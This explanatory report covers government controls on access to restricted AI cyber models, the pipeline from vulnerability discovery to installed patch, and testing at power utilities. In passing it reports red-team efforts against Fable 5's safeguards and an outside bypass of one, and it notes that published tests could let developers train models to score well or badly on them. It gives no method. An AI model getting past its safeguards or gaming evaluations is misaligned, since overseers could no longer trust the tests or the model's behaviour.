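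The promised access could help operators more directly. In Smalley's account, though, Andersen didn't name the partners or the models, or explain how an operator could apply. Andersen's statement shows what CISA intended a day after the order, but it isn't evidence that any small operator has received a model. CISA also has less capacity than it used to, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the order a major test for the diminished agency.

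The order's provision on grants doesn't fill the gap either. Under it, the White House budget office is to look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, but a water utility's usual problem is paying someone to use the tools. The American Hospital Association told hospitals about the order, but a hospital that wants help soon would probably do better to apply to the developers' own programmes or hire an approved security firm.

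### The June suspension

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June, after US officials, the UK's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The government still intervened three days later.

Anthropic said the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received a directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US export-control law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the country. A group of senators later described the Commerce Department's authority for this as "infrequently used" in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter*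 (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The ban on foreign users therefore also cut off the American infrastructure companies that the models were supposed to protect. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The table shows how the government's decisions changed access over the next 18 days.

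| Date | Decision | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Vetted Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce approves a list of organisations | More than 100 US organisations | No customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The approved US organisations, with others to follow | The public, from 1 July |

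The government said it imposed the controls because the models could be diverted to users the United States wants to keep them from. In the letter that imposed the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported his reasoning four days later. The government acted after learning of a report that outside researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards.

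Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, since no developer can make safeguards that resist every attempt. If the government applied this standard to everyone, Anthropic wrote, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

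Anthropic had the better argument about the bypass, because it later showed that much weaker models could produce the same results. The diversion risk is harder to dismiss, because a foreign intelligence service could open an account through a front company, and a developer that can't check a user's nationality may not notice. But this was a weak reason to cut off Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to organisations it had vetted.

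Security leaders also argued against the suspension. A group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, wrote to the administration that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, Axios reported. The group included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The loss to defenders was real but limited, since the suspension's 18 days were only about an eighth of Mythos 5's five-month lead over open-weight models.

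An earlier dispute makes the government's motives harder to judge. In March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down over limits the company wanted on military use of its models. But a week after the June directive, Trump said he didn't see Anthropic as a national-security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

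### How access came back

The first approval came on 26 June, after senior people at Anthropic, including co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials. In a second letter, Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

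The letter's annex listed the approved organisations. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to give them Mythos 5, even if their foreign employees used it, and it could let its own foreign staff use the model again. The controls remained in force for everyone not on the list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number approved at more than 100 companies and institutions. About 200 had been using Mythos earlier in the month. Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations "that operate and defend critical infrastructure", but the number of utilities and hospitals among them isn't publicly known.

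The government restored Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with, four days before the public version. This order makes more sense if its main worry was who would use the models rather than the safeguard that had failed, because it could check a list of a hundred organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing members, American and international, but gave no date. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign government body had the model by then. But an evaluation institute might get access before a foreign power company, so this doesn't show when the other partners regained access.

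Anthropic also promised the US government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to assign technical staff to help with the tests, warn the government quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. Most of this goes further than the executive order, which gives developers a way to share models but doesn't require them to.

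### How voluntary the system is

On the day the government approved the first Mythos 5 users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of the public, at the government's request. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI described the group as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had also approved the partners. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

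In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created under the order, would handle the approvals. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) covered this report along with a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

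The companies' later practice suggests that each of these accounts is partly right. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access applications leaves officials little time to examine each one, but the government helps review applicants for Specialized Access. An ordinary utility therefore probably doesn't need government approval, but a company that wants the least restricted version may.

Developers still have strong reasons to cooperate when officials ask. A&O Shearman predicted in June that taking part might become almost compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny. The suspension showed that the government could take a model off the market within hours. In September, Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic, explaining, "They've done what we asked." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) called this a remarkable turnaround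 after months of clashes.

Some of Trump's allies dislike restrictions on access to American models. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in June that such restrictions would mean abandoning the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks argued that other countries wouldn't follow American rules. The rules don't bind Chinese companies, but an American model with strong hacking ability can still do harm before a Chinese equivalent appears, and a few weeks of restriction give defenders some of that time to prepare.

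### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House says they finished by the deadline, 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

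What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended the August briefings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. According to its sources:

- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and places no restrictions on them once they are public.
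- The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log in detail who used them.
- Several officials would carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
- "Employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30 days.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the last point to mean that a developer's own staff would have limited access to the model during the review. If so, the framework would also restrict how companies use unreleased models internally, a restriction the order does not mention.

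Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models should give more reliable results than testing early versions. But the review then comes at the end of development, when any delay holds up the defenders waiting for the model.

The exclusion of open models follows from the order's voluntary approach. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," referring to two Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A foreign company has little reason to seek the US government's goodwill, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The exclusion also creates a problem for American makers of open models. Some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

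The public still doesn't know several important details, including the threshold, how developers should approach the government, who will review the models, and who counts as a trusted partner. According to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026), officials didn't let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so even the companies there are working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry, in effect, "you know what I mean".

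### Arguments about secrecy

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some secrecy may be unavoidable. If the tests were public, a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile state could work out which abilities worry the NSA most. Revealing where the government stores unreleased models would help thieves.

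These reasons don't cover the whole framework. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is true but isn't a reason for secrecy. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no response.

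Critics from different political camps want the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that protects the public and argued that it can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders wouldn't learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any decision. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian agency oversee advanced AI in public view.

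Secrecy may also weaken the framework. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that weren't at the briefings may not volunteer their models because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favours the large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, who were mostly absent from the preview.

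An infrastructure operator, such as a power company, can't look up the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether officials applied them fairly. The government could publish these criteria, the appeal process and the limits on its own use of models without revealing test questions or partners' names, so the case for keeping them secret looks weak.

In late September the White House announced another agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points that focus on independent audits and companies' internal controls. The White House announced no way to enforce them, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". As Duball describes it, the agreement covers how developers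 control their models and doesn't set out how a utility or hospital could get access to one.

### Access outside the United States

Foreign governments have obtained access mostly by negotiating with the companies. The UK has done best among those whose access is publicly known, and its testing institute, AISI, has tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. AISI probably gets access partly because it can run demanding tests for developers that few other public bodies can. But AISI's access doesn't give British hospitals or water companies a model to use on their own systems.

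Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls cut it off days later, according to Chatham House. On 2 July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get its access back. The EU has some power over the companies through its AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. But that requirement doesn't entitle officials or European operators to use a restricted model.

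In June, members of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced AI. According to the news site The State of AI, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the suspension before the G7 as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Building an equivalent model would take years and a great deal of money, so for now these governments are mostly bargaining for better terms.

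It is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners under the August framework, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The EU declined to comment on the framework, and the UK didn't respond to repeated requests for comment.

Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign defenders and testing institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a shared crisis, and weakens the evidence and cooperation that everyone would need. The argument is persuasive for infrastructure because equipment makers sell across borders. If a German company finds and fixes a flaw in a controller, American utilities that use the same controller benefit. The US government's best counter-argument is that each additional country adds accounts that could be stolen and people who must be checked. That supports vetting foreign partners carefully, but not excluding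 them all at once, as the June directive did.

The companies have offered more access abroad since the suspension, as OpenAI did for Ukraine in September, but a foreign operator's access still depends on US export policy. Its main alternative is an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at moving through networks and which no government can switch off remotely. Many power companies would hesitate to use a Chinese model on sensitive systems, but they can run it on isolated machines without sending any data to its maker. Each time open models catch up, the US government has less control over which foreign defenders can use models that capable, and less reason to exclude them.

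## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

An organisation with access to a model still has to repair the flaws the model finds, usually with help from others. In May, Anthropic described a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to prove their identity. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but if a water utility's pump controllers contain wolfSSL, they stay vulnerable until their maker builds the corrected library into its own software and the utility installs the new version.

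| Step | Who does it | What a model can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to scan | Owner of the code or network | Listing the systems and who looks after each |
| Run the model | Owner, security firm or AI developer | Nearly all of it |
| Confirm each finding | Security engineers | Removing duplicates, triggering the flaw on a test copy |
| Rank the confirmed flaws | Security engineers and people who know the equipment | A first rating |
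| Tell the supplier privately | Whoever found the flaw | Drafting the report |
| Write and test a patch | Supplier or open-source maintainers | A draft patch and most of the tests |
| Distribute the patch | Supplier | Drafting notices to customers |
| Install it | Operator | Routine updates to office computers |
| Check that the flaw is gone | Operator or security firm | Repeating the original test |

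### Finding, confirming and ranking

To choose what to scan, an organisation needs a list of its systems and the people responsible for them. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how the company had to build such a list when it searched its own systems for flaws. AI agents compiled it from cloud records, deployment settings and staff data. A utility would sensibly start with systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, then move to any that can stop the pumps.

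The scan itself needs little human work. Cloudflare divides it among several agents. Some map the code, others each look for one type of flaw, and a third group tries to disprove what they report. A new agent then checks the remaining findings against the code. Models also speed up fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones crash it. Preparing a new program for fuzzing used to take an expert weeks. It now takes a day or less, according to *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) by the security firm Trail of Bits, which warns that this also helps low-skilled attackers.

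Somebody confirms a finding by running the software on a test machine and trying to trigger the flaw. Agents can do this if they have a working copy of the software, but OpenAI found that setting up the copies limited the rest of the work. It also had to learn to tell a false alarm from a test that had failed to run. A controller maker has a harder job, because its test copy may need a real controller with equipment attached. People still improve the results. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the company did best when its experts and its agents taught each other.

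Deciding which flaws to fix first requires knowledge of the organisation's systems as well as of the flaws. A critical flaw in an isolated machine can wait longer than a moderate one in the remote-access system. Models' severity ratings are not yet reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the open-source flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with ranking vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from Anthropic's records.

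### Reporting, patching and installing

The finder reports the flaw to the supplier privately, so that the supplier can prepare a patch before attackers learn of it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the supplier releases one sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies this convention to open-source software and to closed products that Anthropic has permission to test. The deadline stops suppliers from ignoring a report, but it causes problems for operators of heavy equipment. A power company that has to wait six months for a planned shutdown may not have installed the patch when the details become public.

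The supplier repeats the attack against the patched software to confirm that the patch stops it, then tests the software's normal functions to confirm that nothing else has broken. For a controller, the tests cover how it behaves when a sensor fails or when power returns after a cut. The supplier then publishes the update and tells its customers, although a supplier that sells through distributors may not know who owns its controllers.

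The operator should test the patch on a spare device, agree a time to stop the equipment, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong. In some sectors it must also follow rules on patching. If it can't install the patch soon, it can block the connection that an attacker would need.

Afterwards, somebody has to check that the patch is running. OpenAI found a gap between the fixes its engineers had merged (accepted into the main copy of the code) and the fixes its machines were using. This happened at a software company that controls its own servers, so it is likely to happen at a utility with controllers in fifty pumping stations. The utility should check the version on every device and repeat the original test on one of them.

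### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic's best-known figure is that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own code in the programme's first month or so. Anthropic didn't report how many of those flaws people had checked, confirmed or patched. Among individual companies, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Other partners have published less. *Advancing Collective Defense with Project Glasswing* (Maudsley, 2026) describes the work of Akamai, an internet-infrastructure company, but gives no counts.

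Anthropic separately scans open-source code and publishes much more about that work. The table gives the totals across all severities that Anthropic (2026) had recorded by 2 November, including findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| Stage | What counts | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw | 37,966 | 100% |
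| Checked | Findings that an outside security firm has reviewed | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed | Findings the firm judged real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers may not fix | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported | Findings sent to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged | Reports that maintainers have answered | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 629 | 1.7% |

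The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so false alarms are not the main problem. The severity ratings are less certain. By May, people had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Some of the reported findings are unconfirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. Many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

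Maintainers had patched 12.4% of the reported flaws by November, which is a fairer measure of their work than the 1.7% in the table. That is up from 6.1% on 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. On average, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers released about 23 patches. The true number of patches may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

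Some of the flaws are in software that matters to infrastructure. Anthropic's published list includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, which industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and another in DHIS2, a system that health ministries use to manage patient and disease records.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the May results, saying that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the record, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is serious or even real.

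About five months into the project, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. The newer figures are probably more accurate, but they are still Anthropic's own count.

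### Why fixing became the bottleneck

A model can search a thousand projects at once, but the reports go to whoever maintains each project, often a few volunteers. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports when Glasswing began, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws already patched, out of 530 serious ones reported, so it will rise once the slower cases are included.

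Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This model is weaker than Mythos Preview, but the customers didn't need to persuade anyone outside the company to read a report or accept a change. This suggests that the speed of repair depends more on who controls the code than on which model finds the flaw.

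Suppliers that patch flaws faster also create more work for their customers. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring contained over five times as many patches as usual. A release that size adds little work for a company with automatic updates, but noticeably more for a hospital that tests each update against its medical software.

The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Operators therefore also need protection that works before a patch exists, such as separated networks and strong logins.

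### Attempts to speed up repair

One remedy is to send maintainers a proposed fix with the report of the flaw. OpenAI does this in Patch the Planet, which it runs with Trail of Bits and HackerOne, a company that manages bug-bounty schemes. OpenAI said more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part. In its first week, the scheme produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37, according to Hyrax's *AI writes the bug and the patch* (2026).

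Maintainers accepted 37 changes in a week, which is quick, but one week doesn't show that they can keep up that pace. Hyrax also raises the question of who reviews the work when the same type of model finds the flaw and writes the fix. If the model has misunderstood the flaw, its patch and test may contain the same mistake, and the test will pass anyway. A person who knows the code therefore still needs to read the change, which limits how much time the model can save.

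With Anthropic's support, the open-source security project Alpha-Omega also helps maintainers sort reports. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have each started a scheme to coordinate repairs.

Checking code before its release is better still, because a flaw the supplier catches then doesn't require a private report, a customer notice or a pump shutdown. Anthropic said in June that many Glasswing partners were using the model this way. These checks don't fix flaws in controllers already in service.

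OpenAI has gone furthest in automating the whole process. In its system, which it calls a Defense Factory, agents find flaws, reproduce them, send each one to the team responsible and prepare a tested patch. The system grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the list of systems was complete.

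The agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and removing these early saved a lot of checking. They reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After that test, only 0.81% turned out to be false alarms. Agents wrote all the patches, people reviewed the changes that mattered most, and OpenAI had to undo 0.53% of the fixes. These are good results, but OpenAI gives only percentages for most of the work, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws it fixed or how long the repairs took.

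Other software companies report similar gains. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* cites Ramp, a financial-software company whose agents fixed about 100 issues in six days while people reviewed the changes. Ramp and OpenAI can update their own code whenever they like. A supplier of hospital software could copy much of the approach. A water utility could copy the list of systems, the named owner for each flaw and the check after installation, but it would still depend on its suppliers for patches.

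### The federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse was meant to prevent duplicated scanning, confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle coordinates their work but doesn't direct them to fix flaws, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out.

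Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then send them to suppliers. At launch, officials were still building a way to share findings with operators without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

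There is no good public evidence that Gold Eagle is working. At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that its value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the publication that the centre did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, who had opposed the June suspension of Mythos 5, thought the private sector was already doing the job well.

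A supplier may hesitate to report an unfixed flaw to the government because it worries about lawsuits or regulators. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who wants clearer protection. The main protection came from a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, which was due to expire on 30 September. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to ask their lawyers what would protect them without that law.

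The clearinghouse could be most useful at the end of the process, where private schemes do least. The government knows which sectors hostile states are targeting. It could tell a small utility which five patches to install this month, and what to do about equipment it can't patch. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubted that most people would report flaws to Gold Eagle first, but called this sort of advice "a really important role for the government". Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody would know whether the scheme had helped.

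### How a backlog grows

Suppose a power company uses a model to scan software that it writes itself, such as its outage map and its billing system. All the numbers are invented:

- The model produces 100 findings a week, of which 60 are real flaws.
- Each check takes 4 staff hours. The company has 200 hours a week for checking, so it checks 50 findings and confirms 30 flaws.
- It installs 12 patches a week, each of which fixes one flaw.

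Each week, the company's backlog grows by 50 unchecked findings and 18 confirmed but unfixed flaws. After 26 weeks, it has 1,300 unchecked findings, about 780 of them real, and 468 confirmed flaws awaiting a patch, for a total of about 1,248 real flaws. The table shows how different changes would affect these totals.

| Change | Unchecked findings | Confirmed but not fixed | Real flaws still in the software |
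|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 468 | 1,248 |
| Halve the time per check | 0 | 1,248 | 1,248 |
| Scan half as much | 0 | 468 | 1,248, including 780 not yet found |
| Install 24 patches a week | 1,300 | 156 | 936 |
| Halve the time per check and install 24 patches a week | 0 | 936 | 936 |

Installing more patches is the only change that makes the software safer on its own. Faster checks only move flaws from the unchecked backlog to the backlog of confirmed flaws awaiting a patch. Scanning less leaves the fewest flaws on record but removes none from the software. Above 30 patches a week, checking would become the limit because the company would run out of confirmed flaws to fix.

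The company may not need twice the staff to install twice as many fixes. If most of the work is in testing and scheduling an update, an update with 24 fixes takes little more work than one with 12. But one faulty fix would then delay the other 23.

Better ranking would help even more with the worst flaws. Suppose 6 of the 60 real flaws each week are dangerous. If the company works in random order, it fixes about one of them a week and has about 125 left after 26 weeks. If it can identify them at the start, it fixes all 6 every week, along with 6 others. It still has 1,248 unfixed flaws after 26 weeks, but none of them is dangerous. This only works if the first rating is good, and a model that rates nine flaws in ten as serious does little to help the company choose which to fix first.

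A real scan would probably find many flaws at first and fewer later, so the backlog wouldn't grow at the same rate forever. The company would still have to fix the first batch before attackers found the same flaws.

### How to judge a programme

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety, because it rises with more scanning even if nobody fixes anything. It also depends on how a programme treats duplicates and who rates severity. A long list of unfixed flaws can increase the danger if someone steals it.

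Time to an installed fix is a better measure. The clock should start when the model first reports the flaw and stop when the operator has checked the repair. The calculation must include flaws that are still open, because otherwise a supplier that fixes 10 flaws in a week and ignores 90 others could claim an average of one week. It's more honest to report how many of the 100 flaws were fixed within 30, 90 and 180 days.

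The share of exposed systems that have been patched shows whether patches are reaching the sites that most need them. A supplier whose controller is used at 400 sites can report 75% coverage once 300 of them have installed the patch. But if 40 of the 400 sites have left the controller open to the internet, all 40 could be among the 100 that remain unpatched.

The number of incidents prevented would be the best measure, but nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. Researchers can compare members of a programme with similar organisations outside it. Mosk did this for the technology firms in Glasswing, with mixed results. Individual successes are easier to report. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, though this did not involve patching.

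Anthropic publishes the fullest figures, but they only track flaws until maintainers release a patch, and the company warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. OpenAI's playbook recommends measuring whether installed fixes close exposures faster without breaking services, but the company hasn't published that result for its own systems. It has said that water utilities confirmed fixes with its help, without saying how many. Neither company reports how long fixes take to reach operators or what share of exposed equipment has them.

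An operator can collect much of this itself. For each flaw, it needs to record the dates it learned of the problem, received a patch, installed it and checked the result, along with the number of devices affected and repaired. A small utility could keep this in a spreadsheet. After a few months, it would know whether to press its supplier for faster patches or its own managers for an earlier shutdown.

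## Power companies

A power company could use a restricted model on anything from its billing system to the devices that disconnect high-voltage lines. Whether it may test a system depends on who owns it, and the test method should depend on whether the system is controlling live equipment. In North America, mandatory reliability rules also affect how soon the company must deal with a patch and how it can share details of its equipment with an AI developer.

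### What a company can test

Office systems, such as email and billing, are the easiest to test because the company controls most of them and can restore them from a backup. Their security also affects the grid, since an attacker may be able to reach the control network through an office network that is poorly separated from it. Control-centre software shows staff the state of the grid and lets them send commands to substations. Substation devices include protective relays, which measure the current on a power line and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault, such as a fallen tree touching the line.

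| Material | Whose permission the company needs | Safest way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Office systems | Its own, and the provider's for hosted systems | Live, within agreed limits |
| Control-centre software | Its own, though the supplier's licence may forbid reverse-engineering | On a cloned system with no connection to the grid |
| Substation devices | The same | On a spare device in a laboratory |
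| Settings, firewall rules and network diagrams | Its own, subject to the rules on protected information | As files, away from the equipment |
| Suppliers' source code | The supplier's | At the supplier |

Reviewing the settings files probably gives the most useful results for the least risk. A model can check the firewall rules without sending any messages to the equipment, and can find, for example, that an office printer can reach a substation. Denaburg, who manages cybersecurity programmes at the American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents community-owned utilities, says the newest models can review configurations as well as code. They can sometimes chain several minor weaknesses into a working attack. The company should give the model the settings of connected systems together, because settings that look harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. The supplier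 is usually better placed to use the model to find flaws in the code itself.

### Why engineers test copies

Fuzzing sends a device thousands of malformed messages, and an old controller may freeze when it receives one. If a relay freezes, a fault on its line could damage equipment or endanger people before the backup protection responds. A working exploit could open a breaker and cut off power to customers. AI agents add to the risk because they can send the next command before an engineer has understood the last one.

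Engineers can instead connect a spare relay to a test set, a machine that feeds it simulated currents and voltages. They can then let the model attack the relay and check that it still trips when it should. The US Department of Energy is also funding research on larger test systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes work under the department's AI-FORTS programme that uses emulated testbeds, which imitate equipment in software. NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is developing Cyber-GOAT, an AI tool that autonomously carries out realistic test attacks on OT.

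Tests on copies can give different results from tests on the real devices, though. The spare relay may run newer firmware (built-in software) than the relays in the field, and an emulator may not reproduce a fault that depends on timing. The real devices may therefore be vulnerable even if the model finds no flaw on a copy. If it does find one, engineers can check whether the real devices run the same version.

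### How long a patch can wait

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The cybersecurity standards are known as Critical Infrastructure Protection, or CIP. NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the version now in force, sets two deadlines for patches:

- At least once every 35 days, the company must evaluate newly released security patches and decide which ones apply to its equipment.
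- Within 35 days of completing that evaluation, it must install each applicable patch, write a dated plan to reduce the risk, or revise an existing plan.

A company can therefore take up to 70 days after a patch comes out to install it or have a plan. The plan must include a timeframe, but the standard sets no maximum, and a senior manager can approve an extension. Companies need this flexibility for equipment they can't switch off in summer, but it also lets them leave a known flaw open for most of a year while complying fully.

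The deadlines apply only once a supplier releases a patch. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), guidance from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, points this out and recommends looking for all vulnerabilities anyway. If Mythos finds a flaw in a relay, the patch rule doesn't require the company to do anything until the manufacturer releases a fix.

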